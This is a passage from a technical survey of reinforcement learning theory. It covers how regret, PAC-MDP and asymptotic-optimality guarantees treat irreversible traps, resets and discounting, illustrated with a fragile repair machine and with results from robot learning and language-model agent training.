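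SA·(B + sp(h*))/η².

Zurek and Chen prove a matching lower bound using hard examples whose span is zero and whose difficulty comes entirely from B.

For the fragile machine, this gives about 40,000 samples at a tolerance of 0.1. For a machine with ε = 0.000001 and a span of 500,000, the weakly communicating formula gives 200 million. A trap that ruins an agent in a single run can thus have a lower sample bound than a very slow repair. (Both figures are worst-case rates.)

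All this depends on the simulator having the right probabilities. If an engineer builds one from the records of a machine that has never broken, the records contain no data on repairs, and the engineer must get ε from somewhere else.

Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, extend these results to agents that must also keep a second long-run average above a threshold, such as keeping the machine working at least 90 percent of the time. If the policy may miss the threshold by η, the number of samples has the same form as before. If it must meet the threshold exactly, the number grows by a factor of 1/ζ², where ζ is a lower bound on the margin by which the most cautious policy exceeds the threshold. In the machine example, a working machine never breaks under careful operation, so the margin is 0.1 and the number of samples is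 multiplied by 100.

The extension needs stronger conditions. The span in its formula bounds the bias span of every deterministic policy, for both the reward and the constraint, and the proof also assumes a condition on the variance of discounted rewards.

The algorithm also returns a mixture of policies. The agent draws one of them at the start and follows it forever. With p = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, fast operation keeps the machine working 83 percent of the time. The best mixture chooses fast operation in 60 percent of runs and careful operation in the rest. This meets the 90 percent requirement on average, but most individual runs violate it.

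### Episodes that end in a reset

With episodic resets, the agent acts in the real environment and earns real rewards, but it is reset to a start state after every H steps. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) proves a regret bound for this setting with an algorithm called UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration). UCBVI plans backwards from the last step of the episode. It adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action, which shrinks as the agent tries the action more often.

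An agent can collect at most H units of reward in H steps, so UCBVI caps every estimated value at H. The proof for UCBVI uses this cap where the proof for UCRL2 uses the diameter, so the UCBVI proof does not need a path out of a bad state.

Over K episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

30·H·L·√(SAK) + 2500·H²·S²·A·L² + 4·H^(3/2)·√(KL),

where L is the logarithm of 5HSAT/δ and T = KH is the total number of steps. The first term is of order √(HSAT), which matches the lower bound apart from logarithms. The bound has √H in place of H for much the same reason that UCRL2B has √D in place of D. Azar and colleagues use the fact that the variances of the next state's value, added up over an episode, equal the variance of the episode's total reward, which cannot exceed H².

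For two states, two actions, episodes of 100 steps and δ = 0.05, the bound becomes informative only after about 290 billion steps, when it drops below T.

Suppose the repair machine has p = 0.01 and ε = 0, and every episode lasts 100 steps and starts with a working machine. When the machine breaks, the agent loses only what it would have earned in the rest of the episode. A fast step earns an extra 0.5 but has a 1 percent chance of breaking the machine, so fast is better whenever the expected reward from the remaining steps is below 50. The best policy is therefore to choose careful for the first 31 steps and fast for the last 69, which earns 65.5 on average. Always choosing careful earns 50, and always choosing fast earns 63.4 on average.

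This best policy breaks the machine in 50% of episodes. In a single long run, the best policy for the same machine never uses the fast setting. The reset therefore changes which actions are mistakes, as well as making mistakes less harmful.

Resetting also removes the linear lower bound. Suppose the agent has either this fragile machine or the safe one with p = 0, and runs it fast until it breaks. On the safe machine it has no regret. On the fragile one it loses 2.1 per episode compared with the best policy, but the first breakage comes within 1.6 episodes on average, and the agent then knows which machine it has. Its expected regret is therefore about 3.3, however long the run lasts. Without resets, the regrets on the two machines add up to at least T/2 − 100.

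That advantage disappears as the episodes get longer:

| Episode length | Expected reward of the best policy | Expected reward of always fast | Loss from one all-fast episode | Episodes in a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65.5 | 63.4 | 2.1 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 516 | 100 | 416 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,016 | 100 | 4,916 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,016 | 100 | 499,916 | 1 |

In each row, the agent still loses at most one episode to a trap, but in the last row that episode is the entire run. There H = T, so the expression √(HSAT) becomes T·√(SA), which is 2T for this machine and more than the agent could lose.

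### What a reset is supposed to do

Episodic regret counts only the rewards within episodes, which amounts to assuming that resets carry no penalty. If replacing a broken machine carries a penalty of more than 50 units of reward, the best policy in the 100-step example is careful from start to finish. *Leave no Trace*, a 2017 paper on robot learning, notes that such penalties vary, since breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

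An agent that decides when to reset can take the cost of resetting into account. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports that higher reset costs generally lead agents to learn policies that reset less often. In five simulated robot tasks, agents that chose when to reset achieved a final reward rate that was in many cases similar to the rate with scheduled resets, and in a few cases higher. According to the paper, scheduled resets make the problem easier because they eliminate the states from which the agent cannot recover. An agent that chooses when to reset has to learn to recognise those states.

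In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) model interventions as random resets, with a small probability at every step that the agent returns to a start state. For the permanently fragile machine, this probability serves as the missing ε. Fast becomes the better setting once resets come more often than about every 101 steps, so an agent trained with frequent resets may learn the wrong policy for operating without them.

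In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) argue that resetting speeds up learning in their small tabular tasks without changing the solution the agent finally reaches.

Sharma and colleagues say that training typically includes a reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, or every few seconds to few minutes of robot time. They consider it reasonable for a person to intervene every few hours or days, or every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. In the repair example, that change lowers ε from about 0.01 to as little as 0.000001.

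### Robots without resets

Without a simulator or resets, the only recoverability assumptions left are structural: a finite diameter, a finite span or a weakly communicating world. Robotics researchers have tested practical algorithms in this setting. These algorithms use neural networks and have no regret bounds, so the experiments do not test the theorems, but they show how much ordinary training relies on resets.

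In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies, one to perform the task and another to return to the start. Before the robot acts, the program estimates how well the reset policy could recover from the action. If the estimate is below a threshold, the program blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. A person resets the robot only after the reset policy has failed a fixed number of times.

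In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78 percent without slowing learning. In a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually earned the same reward. For a simulated cheetah running near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and earned more reward.

An agent can also fail without doing anything irreversible. One of the tasks is to swing a ball on a string into a cup, which the agent can undo at any time by tipping the ball out. An agent trained only on this task, in one uninterrupted run, catches the ball once and keeps it in the cup because that gives the maximum reward. It never learns to catch the ball from below. Its regret in that run is low, but it failed when the experimenters tested it on a new attempt from the starting position.

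The method still needs some accidents because, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, an agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and experienced a manual reset. The repair agent has the same difficulty with ε.

In 2021, Sharma and colleagues tested a standard algorithm on two simulated animals, a running cheetah and a fish that had to swim to a target. Performance fell sharply for both as the interval between resets grew from 1,000 to 200,000 steps. The cheetah did worse because the algorithm estimates the value of each state from its estimate for the next, and the errors build up over long episodes. Cutting this chain of estimates every 1,000 steps fixed the problem for the cheetah. It did not help the fish, because the fish must leave the target before it can practise again.

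They then compared algorithms designed for rare resets on six robot tasks, with a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. These are the final scores on three of the tasks, where 1 is the maximum:

| Training method | Moving a mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward and reset policies, rare resets | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
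| R3L (seeks out unfamiliar states), rare resets | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| VaPRL (uses demonstrations), rare resets | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Standard algorithm, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the peg task, a robot that can insert a peg can in principle pull it out again, but without resets the peg tended to get stuck around the goal. A way back may therefore help little even when it exists. Where training without frequent resets did work, it could make the agent less sensitive to its starting position. When the mug task started from random positions, the agent trained with frequent resets lost 37.4 percent of its score, while VaPRL, which trained without them, lost 2 percent.

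Those scores are now out of date. *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) introduced an algorithm that learns when to switch between the task and the reset. It beat earlier reset-free methods on the benchmark as a whole, and on the door and peg tasks it matched or exceeded training with frequent resets.

More recent tests include states the robot cannot recover from. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) gives each task an adjustable setting that makes irreversible accidents more likely, for example by moving the target closer to the edge of a table. As this setting was increased, the share of runs in which an agent trained without resets got permanently stuck rose from 0.10 to 0.95. The share stayed at zero for agents trained with resets.

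Shaik and Venkataraman also built an otherwise identical version of the table task in which a shelf within the robot's reach catches whatever falls. Objects left the table just as often, but none got permanently stuck, because the shelf makes that impossible. The equal number of falls is more informative, because it means that the two groups of agents acted equally carefully and only the consequences of their errors differed.

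In a simpler navigation task, both R3L and the method from *Leave no Trace* got trapped in nearly every run at the highest setting. An agent that planned with a learned model of the world also got trapped while exploring, but its final policy crossed the danger zone at high speed without getting trapped.

The benchmark labels a state irreversible when a search finds no way back. Shaik and Venkataraman describe this as a lower bound on irreversibility, but a search can miss a route, so the benchmark may also label some recoverable states irreversible. In a task where a walking robot wears out its motors, the agents with resets score zero because the reset comes before the motors fail, so the score is not evidence that they learned to be careful.

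Large pretrained models have the same weakness. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) took two robot models pretrained on many human demonstrations and trained them further on simulated pick-and-place tasks of 80 steps each. With a reset before every task, both models reached a success rate of 65 percent. The rates fell to 37 and 25 percent with a reset every 320 steps, and to 0 and 2 percent with one every 2,560 steps. Objects drifted apart and eventually out of reach, after which the robot could earn no reward to learn from.

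Returning the arm to its usual position between tasks, which needs no human help, raised the second model's success by 10 percentage points at the longest interval. The largest gain came from a simple check at the end of each task. If an object had fallen off the table or lay out of reach, the program reset the scene. This check raised success from 14 to 64 percent, and it remained the best method when each method was allowed 1,000 resets. Two methods that trained the robot to rearrange the objects itself brought no improvement.

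These robots could do without most resets as long as something undid the accidents they couldn't reverse themselves. In the simulation, a program can read every object's position, but on a real table someone has to notice the problem and pick the object up. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) let the agent request that help itself, and it needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps.

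### Fresh environments for language-model agents

Developers who train language models to act as agents can usually reset the environment with very little effort. In a typical software task, each attempt starts in a new container, an isolated copy of the files and programs the task needs. The model edits files and runs commands, and an automatic test assigns a reward. The developer then discards the container, so a model that deletes the whole project ruins only that attempt.

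Some common training methods depend on resets because they score an attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same task. The comparison is fair only if all the attempts start from the same state.

Replacing the container undoes everything the agent did inside it. But if the agent also has live access to a mail server, a payment system or a public code library, replacing the container does not recall an email, return a payment or remove a faulty program from the computers of people who have downloaded it. Only part of the state then resets between attempts, and for the part that carries over, all the attempts form a single run.

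The risks add up accordingly. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of doing permanent damage outside the container, a million attempts do such damage at least once with probability 63 percent. (Deployment has further lasting effects that no reset reaches.)

Physical equipment has no stored copy to restore. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write reset programs for real robots. In one task, a robot inserts a graphics card into a motherboard. To reset the task, the program locates the card with a camera, then has the robot grip it, pull it out and carry it to a parking position. The program can also detect failures and try again. This makes resets easier, but the program can restore only what the arm can put back. If the robot cracks the motherboard, removing the card does not return the task to its starting state.

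Regret can also omit damage that carries over from one episode to the next. Azar and colleagues' formula compares the agent in each episode with the best policy from that episode's starting state. Suppose an agent gets its account with an outside service closed during the first episode, and nobody reopens it. The agent and the benchmark policy both start every later episode without the account, so the formula counts none of the resulting loss in those episodes as regret.

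## Guarantees that judge the agent only from where it already stands

Episodic regret does not count damage carried over between episodes. Theorists can also exclude past damage from the regret of a single run by comparing the agent at every step with the best policy from its current state.

### Counting mistakes

The comparison usually uses discounted reward, in which a reward k steps ahead has weight γᵏ. Multiplying the total by 1 − γ gives a value between 0 and 1. Let V*(s) be the value of the best policy from state s, and let V_t(s_t) be the value of what the learner will actually do from its state at step t. That step is a mistake if

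V_t(s_t) < V*(s_t) − η.

An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes it makes in an unlimited run is at most polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/η, 1/δ and the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Jan Leike's 2016 thesis, credits Kakade (2003) with the first such bounds.

The approach grew out of the E3 ("explicit explore or exploit") algorithm by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. A state counts as known once the agent has tried all its actions often enough to estimate where they lead. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least. In a known state, it computes two plans, one that maximizes reward within the known states and one that maximizes the chance of reaching an unknown state within a fixed number of steps. Kearns and Singh prove that if the first plan is not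 near-optimal, the second has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state, because the best policy must get its extra reward by visiting unknown states.

When E3 maximizes average reward, it is compared only with policies whose average settles quickly from every starting state, so its guarantee again depends on recoverability. The return mixing time of a policy is the number of steps after which its expected average reward stays within a tolerance of its gain, whatever the starting state. In the repair example with p = 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.1, this time is 83 steps for "always fast" if ε = 0.1, and about 5,000 steps for "always careful" if ε = 0.001. If ε = 0, "always careful" has no return mixing time, because its average is 0.5 starting from W and 0 starting from B.

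The discounted version of E3 needs no such condition. After a polynomial number of steps, the algorithm stops in some state, possibly the broken one, and outputs a policy that is near-optimal from that state.

R-max, by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, replaces the two plans with one. Until the agent has tried an action m times in a given state, it plans as if that action led to the maximum reward forever. If the resulting policy falls more than η short of the best, then within the effective horizon the agent must have a chance of roughly η or more of reaching a state and taking an action it has tried fewer than m times there. This can happen at most m·S·A times, so the agent makes at most about m·S·A/(η(1−γ)) mistakes, ignoring logarithms.

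This argument does not require the agent to return to an earlier state. If the agent falls into a trap, it never tests the actions outside, but the best policy from inside the trap cannot use them either. The proof also does not use the diameter, because values cannot differ by more than 1 on this scale. According to Leike's thesis, the best bound known in 2016 was for a discounted version of UCRL2. On the same scale, that bound is of order N/(η²(1−γ)), where N is the number of transitions with positive probability.

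Suppose R-max runs the repair machine with p = 0.01, ε = 0, γ = 0.999 and m = 1,000, and tries the fast setting first. The agent keeps choosing fast until the machine breaks, which takes 100 steps on average. Until then, its value is about 0.09 and a careful policy's is 0.5, so with η = 0.1 nearly every step is a mistake. Once the machine is in B, both values are zero, so the agent makes no further mistakes.

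The count therefore stops at about 100. Over a million steps, the agent earns about 100 units of reward, while a careful agent earns 500,000. If the machine is the safe one, with p = 0, R-max makes no mistakes. R-max therefore does well on both machines by the PAC-MDP count, whereas no algorithm can have sublinear regret on both.

Another measure adds up the shortfalls V*(s_t) − V_t(s_t) instead of counting the large ones. He and colleagues (2021) and Liu and Su (2021) proved bounds on this type of discounted regret. Plaut and colleagues group these bounds with other guarantees that compare the agent's policy with the optimal one only on the states the agent visits. In the broken-machine example, the sum stops growing at about 41 (100 steps with a shortfall of 0.41 each).

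### Any computable environment

The same criterion extends to environments that are not MDPs. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) allow the next observation and reward to depend on the whole history through any computable rule, so the agent may never see the same situation twice. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal over a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, the gap between the best value achievable from the current history and the agent's value tends to zero. An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap tends to zero on average over time. A weakly optimal agent may make serious errors forever, as long as their share of its steps tends to zero.

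Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent trapped in "hell" counts as optimal under either definition. They say this seems unavoidable for learning algorithms in non-ergodic environments, including PAC algorithms for arbitrary finite MDPs.

This criterion is still demanding. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal over all deterministic computable environments. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing down for long stretches, because each one lowers its value. In a second environment, a stretch of down slightly longer than any the agent still takes unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent has the same experience in both environments, so it never discovers the higher reward, and its value stays at least 1/4 below the optimal value.

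An agent that explores at random times can avoid this. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores infinitely often but less and less frequently. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) present Inq, an agent that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. They prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, provided its effective horizon stays bounded.

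Thompson sampling is a simpler method. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that its expected shortfall tends to zero, in any countable class that contains the true environment. As with a PAC guarantee, the probability of a large shortfall eventually drops below any δ, but the result doesn't bound how long this takes.

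*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) gives sharper results for smaller classes of arbitrary environments, those that are finite or compact. In the deterministic case, it also bounds the number of steps on which the agent's value is more than a given amount below optimal, as a PAC-MDP guarantee does for MDPs.

### A formal definition of recoverability

None of these guarantees limits what the agent loses on the way. To get from them to ordinary regret, Leike and colleagues add an assumption about the environment. Let V*(h_t) be the best value obtainable from the history before step t. An environment is recoverable if

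sup over policies π of | E[V*(h_t) after optimal play] − E[V*(h_t) after following π] | → 0 as t → ∞.

The formula compares the reward an expert can still expect to earn from step t onward in two copies of the environment. In one, the expert has acted from the beginning. In the other, the most harmful saboteur acted for t − 1 steps before the expert took over. The formula uses the absolute value of the difference because the expert maximizes discounted reward, and a more patient policy might leave the agent in a better position. If the difference vanishes as t grows, then late in the run it hardly matters who acted before.

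The result depends on how far ahead the expert looks. With p = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, a saboteur who always chooses fast leaves the repair machine broken about 91 percent of the time. If the effective horizon is fixed at 1,000 steps, a broken machine is worth 0.25 less than a working one, so the difference stays near 0.23 forever. The machine is therefore not recoverable by this definition, even though every breakage gets repaired. With an effective horizon of 100,000 steps, the difference falls to 0.0045, because the repair takes up only about 1 percent of the horizon.

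As the horizon grows, the difference tends to 0. Leike and colleagues state this for every weakly communicating MDP with finitely many states, including those where the agent sees only part of the state. If ε = 0, the difference tends to 0.5 instead.

Ergodicity concerns whether the agent can return to states, while recoverability concerns whether it can regain value. Suppose a traveller burns a bridge behind her, but the far bank is as good a place to live as the near one. She can never go back, so her world is not ergodic in either sense, but it is recoverable. Strict ergodicity also requires every policy to return to every state, whereas recoverability requires only that the optimal policy regain the value. Traps that no policy can reach do not affect recoverability, so the machine with p = ε = 0 that starts in W is recoverable even though it is multichain.

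### From asymptotic optimality to sublinear regret

Leike and colleagues prove that if an environment is recoverable and an agent is asymptotically optimal in it in mean, then the agent's ordinary, undiscounted regret is sublinear. The benchmark is again the best policy from the beginning of the run. The discount function must meet three conditions:

- every future step has positive weight;
- the weights never increase;
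- the effective horizon grows more slowly than t.

Each condition rules out a way for an agent to do well when judged by discounted value but badly when judged by regret. An agent can waste any step with zero weight without reducing its discounted value. If the weights rise and fall, it can make the errors that lose the most reward on steps with low weight. If the horizon grows in proportion to t, exploring for one full horizon can lose a fixed fraction of all the reward so far, and the agent may do this infinitely often.

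The proof joins the two assumptions. Recoverability means that, late in the run, the learner's position is worth about as much as the benchmark's. Asymptotic optimality means that the learner obtains nearly all the value of its own position. From some step t₀ on, the learner's discounted reward is therefore at most η below that of the benchmark. A technical lemma converts this into a limit on regret over T steps:

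Regret(T) ≤ t₀ + η(T − t₀ + 1) + ((1+η)/(1−η))·H_T(η).

Here H_T(η) is the number of steps after T that carry all but a fraction η of the weight. Dividing by T makes the first and last terms vanish and leaves about η, which can be arbitrarily small. The theorem gives no rate because nothing bounds t₀. Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for classes this large.

The discount conditions are in tension with the recoverability assumption. Ordinary discounting with a fixed γ meets all three conditions, but even weakly communicating MDPs are generally not recoverable under it. They become recoverable if the horizon grows, but the discount conditions limit how fast it can grow. Leike and colleagues suggest the weights e^(−√t)/√t, which place 95 percent of the remaining weight on the next 6,000 steps at step one million and on the next 60,000 at step one hundred million.

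Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment and follows the optimal discounted policy may have linear regret, because short-sighted discounting can make a trap attractive.

Low regret does not imply asymptotic optimality in mean, either. Suppose a bandit has one arm that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0, and an agent pulls the bad arm on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its regret grows only logarithmically, but with a fixed γ, its value is at least 1 − γ below the best on each of those steps, so the gap does not converge to zero.

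### Trying everything

Asymptotic optimality does not require an agent to avoid traps, and may require it to search them for hidden rewards. Leike's thesis states the dilemma in a sentence credited to Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." Cohen and colleagues prove a general version in their 2020 paper.

Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation in which a fixed course of action would cause the event with at least a fixed positive probability. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible. They prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments, including stochastic ones, and the true environment satisfies an assumption called No Heaven, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. One such event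 is the agent's destruction, and if that becomes inaccessible, they call the agent "incapacitated".

No Heaven requires that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1, the value of maximum reward forever. The proof then shows that the agent must try everything:

1. Suppose the agent tries some action in a recurring situation exactly n times and never again.
2. Consider a second environment that behaves like the true one until try number n + 1 and gives maximum reward forever after it. This environment is also computable, and the agent's experience never rules it out.
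3. In the second environment, one more try has a value of 1. By No Heaven, the agent's actual value stays below 1 by some margin. The agent is therefore suboptimal there infinitely often, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality.
4. The agent must therefore try the action infinitely often. The same argument extends to longer plans one step at a time, since an agent that has completed all but the last step of a plan may again be one action away from paradise.
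5. If each try causes the event with probability at least q, the chance that it has not happened after n tries is at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which tends to zero.

The fragile repair machine satisfies No Heaven because the best long-run policy earns 0.5 per step. While the machine works, the agent can always choose fast, which breaks it with probability 0.01, so a breakage cannot become inaccessible before it happens. The agent therefore breaks the machine with probability 1.

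The No Heaven assumption fails on the safe machine, where fast gives a reward of 1 forever. An agent that earns the maximum has nothing better to look for and can stop exploring. This exception is narrow, because the assumption allows an agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it does not do so for nearly all of its effective horizon. If the machine's best setting gave a reward of 0.9 and the agent still thought a reward of 1 possible, the assumption would hold. Designers could deliberately supply a heaven, but Cohen and colleagues remark that this would amount to freezing the agent's policy. They add that the asymptotically optimal agents proposed so far try everything even when the assumption fails.

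For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the conclusion covers only dangers the agent could cause in situations that make up a positive share of its time. Cohen and colleagues count Thompson sampling among these agents, although Leike and colleagues had left open whether it qualifies.

### Which learners the result covers

No program that runs on a real computer satisfies the theorem's premise. Lattimore and Hutter show that for any computable deterministic policy, there is a computable environment that predicts the policy's next action and rewards only other actions. Cohen and colleagues note that a simple modification extends this result to policies that act at random, so neither Inq nor any other agent with its guarantee is computable.

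A similar conclusion holds even for a much smaller class. Suppose an agent must be asymptotically optimal on just two repair machines, the safe one and the fragile one with ε = 0, and its effective horizon is long enough that the careful setting is better on the fragile machine. The agent must choose the fast setting infinitely often on the safe machine. Because the two machines look the same until a breakage, it breaks the fragile one with probability 1. R-max, a practical algorithm, breaks the fragile machine within a few hundred steps.

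An event that has probability 1 may also take a very long time to happen. Suppose an agent runs the fragile machine fast with probability 1/t at step t. It is certain to break the machine eventually, but the chance that it has done so is only 13 percent after a million steps and reaches one half after about 10³⁰ steps. If the machine has a limited working life, the rate of exploration matters more than the certainty that the agent would eventually break it.

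The technical label "incapacitated" covers more than the word's ordinary meaning. If someone fits a guard that makes breakage impossible, the event becomes inaccessible and the agent counts as incapacitated, even though it has lost nothing of value. Cohen and colleagues concede that the label would not suit a chess program that cannot destroy itself. They argue that it does suit an advanced agent in the real world, for which being unable to destroy itself would mean a huge loss of ordinary abilities.

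They also overstate the scope of their results by claiming that these apply to any agent that "cannot exclude a priori any computable environment". Their own discussion of Bayes-optimal agents shows otherwise. AIXI, an idealized Bayes-optimal agent, gives every computable environment some probability, but it is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring.

In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while an uncertain action gives 0 before some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the date never coming, and it uses γ = 0.9. Trying the uncertain action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent should explore early on. If a try at step 100 gives 0, the probability that the date never comes rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.456, so the agent takes the safe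 action from then on.

This agent gives up half of the available reward forever if the date was step 200, but stopping saves it if the uncertain action could also have destroyed it. Cohen and colleagues consider such behaviour reasonable given their theorem, and they propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor.

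## How average and discounted reward weigh a single catastrophic loss

Most regret bounds use average reward, while PAC-MDP and asymptotic guarantees usually use discounted reward. Entering a trap can be optimal under one criterion but not the other, even for an agent that knows exactly what the trap does.

### One-time and permanent losses

If an accident at step t reduces the agent's reward by L once and has no later effect, the average reward over T steps falls by L/T. This tends to zero as T grows, so the gain (the long-run average reward) stays the same however large L is. If the accident instead reduces the reward by d on every step from t onward, the average over T steps falls by d·(T − t)/T, which tends to d however late the drop begins.

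Discounting gives a reward at step t the weight γᵗ. The one-time loss therefore lowers the discounted total by γᵗ·L, and the permanent drop lowers it by d·(γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹ + …):

| Accident at step t | Fall in average reward | Fall in discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| One-time loss of L | 0 | γᵗ·L |
| Permanent drop of d per step | d | γᵗ·d/(1−γ) |

With γ = 0.99, a permanent drop in reward of 0.5 per step weighs as much as a one-time loss of 50 at the step where the drop begins. At step 1,000, either one lowers the discounted total by only about 0.002. The agent would therefore accept a permanent drop of 0.5 per step from step 1,000 in exchange for an extra 0.003 now.

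Recurring accidents do lower the gain. If the agent loses L every n steps on average, the gain falls by L/n. Repair times affect the gain of the fast setting in this way when ε is positive. Regret over a finite run also includes a one-time loss in full, but a sublinear bound still allows such a loss, and a single accident may account for all the regret that the bound allows.

### The discount threshold in the repair example

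Take the fragile machine with p = 0.01 and ε = 0. An agent that is always careful has a discounted value of 0.5/(1−γ). The value V of always choosing fast satisfies V = 1 + γ(1−p)·V, because the machine survives each step with probability 1 − p and earns nothing once it breaks. Therefore

V = 1/(1 − γ(1−p)).

This is higher than the value of careful whenever γ < 1/(1+p), or about 0.9901. The weighting formulas give the same threshold. One fast step earns an extra 0.5 now, but with probability p it loses 0.5 per step from the next step on, an expected discounted loss of γ·p·0.5/(1−γ). The gain and the loss are equal at γ = 1/(1+p).

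| γ | Effective horizon | Value of careful | Value of fast | Discounted optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 9.2 | fast |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 50.25 | fast |
| 0.995 | 200 | 100 | 66.9 | careful |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 | 91.0 | careful |

At γ = 0.99, the fast policy has a discounted value a quarter of a unit higher than the careful policy, so the agent runs the machine until it breaks. Its regret is linear even though it has nothing left to learn. At γ = 0.995, the careful policy is optimal and has no regret. This is an example of the warning in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that discounting can make a trap attractive.

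If the machine can be repaired, the threshold for ε below p becomes 1/(1+p−ε), or 0.9911 when ε = 0.001. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore still chooses fast, and loses 0.409 per step on average even though every breakage is eventually repaired. Its effective horizon is 100 steps, so it hardly distinguishes a repair that takes 1,000 steps from one that never comes.

The less likely the fast setting is to break the machine, the longer the effective horizon must be for the careful setting to be optimal under discounting. If the fast setting breaks the machine once in a million steps on average, the effective horizon must exceed a million steps. For any fixed γ below 1, if the breakage probability is nonzero but small enough, the discounted optimum is to run the machine on the fast setting until it breaks.

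### Breaking the ties that average reward leaves

A finite start-up period doesn't affect the gain, so a sensible policy and a very wasteful one can have the same gain. An agent that walks straight to the machine with ε = 0.1 has a gain of 0.909, and so does one that first takes a detour of 10,000 steps without reward.

Bias optimality breaks this tie. A policy's bias is measured against its own gain, and a bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among the policies with the optimal gain. The detour lowers the bias by 0.909 × 10,000, or about 9,090, so a bias-optimal agent avoids it.

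Dewanto and Gallagher connect these quantities through an expansion that David Blackwell published in 1962:

discounted value = gain/(1−γ) + bias + a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

A permanent drop in reward per step lowers the gain, while a one-time loss lowers the bias. As γ approaches 1, the gain term in the discounted value outgrows the bias term, so even the smallest permanent drop outweighs any one-time loss. A bias-optimal agent would give up a billion units once to avoid losing 0.001 per step forever, but a discounting agent would do so only if its effective horizon exceeded 10¹² steps.

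The ties are most serious when every policy ends in ruin. Suppose the careful setting also breaks the fragile machine, but only once in a billion steps. Both settings then have a gain of zero, so average reward ranks a machine that lasts 100 steps equally with one that lasts a billion. Bias optimality ranks the careful setting higher because it earns 500 million units before the breakage, against 100 for the fast setting. Average reward thus gives a permanent loss its full weight only if some policy can avoid it. Dewanto and Gallagher describe the same problem in episodic tasks modelled with a final state that gives zero reward forever, where every policy has a gain of zero.

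Two policies can have the same gain and bias but different discounted values. For example, receiving 2 units now gives the same total as receiving 1 unit now and 1 on the next step, but the discounted values are 2 and 1 + γ. Arthur Veinott's 1969 criteria break such ties by comparing further terms of the expansion. In a finite MDP, they lead to Blackwell optimality, which means that a policy maximizes discounted value for every γ from some point up to 1.

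A Blackwell-optimal policy always exists in a finite MDP. Each policy's discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies either coincide everywhere or cross finitely many times. Because the number of stationary deterministic policies is also finite, their ranking stops changing after the last crossing. On the fragile machine with a perfectly safe careful setting, the only crossing is at γ = 0.9901, and the careful policy is Blackwell-optimal.

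With more choices, the ranking can change back and forth as γ increases. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) give an example with three actions, all with zero gain. The first gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, the second has a discounted value of 6γ − 8γ², and the third has (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first action is optimal up to γ = 1/4, the second is better between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first is optimal again from 1/2 on. But at γ = 3/4 the third action ties with the first, so a program that solves the problem at that value may return the third action, which is not Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which every discounted optimum, not just one of them, is Blackwell-optimal. They note that earlier authors, including Dewanto and Gallagher,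 had overlooked this distinction.

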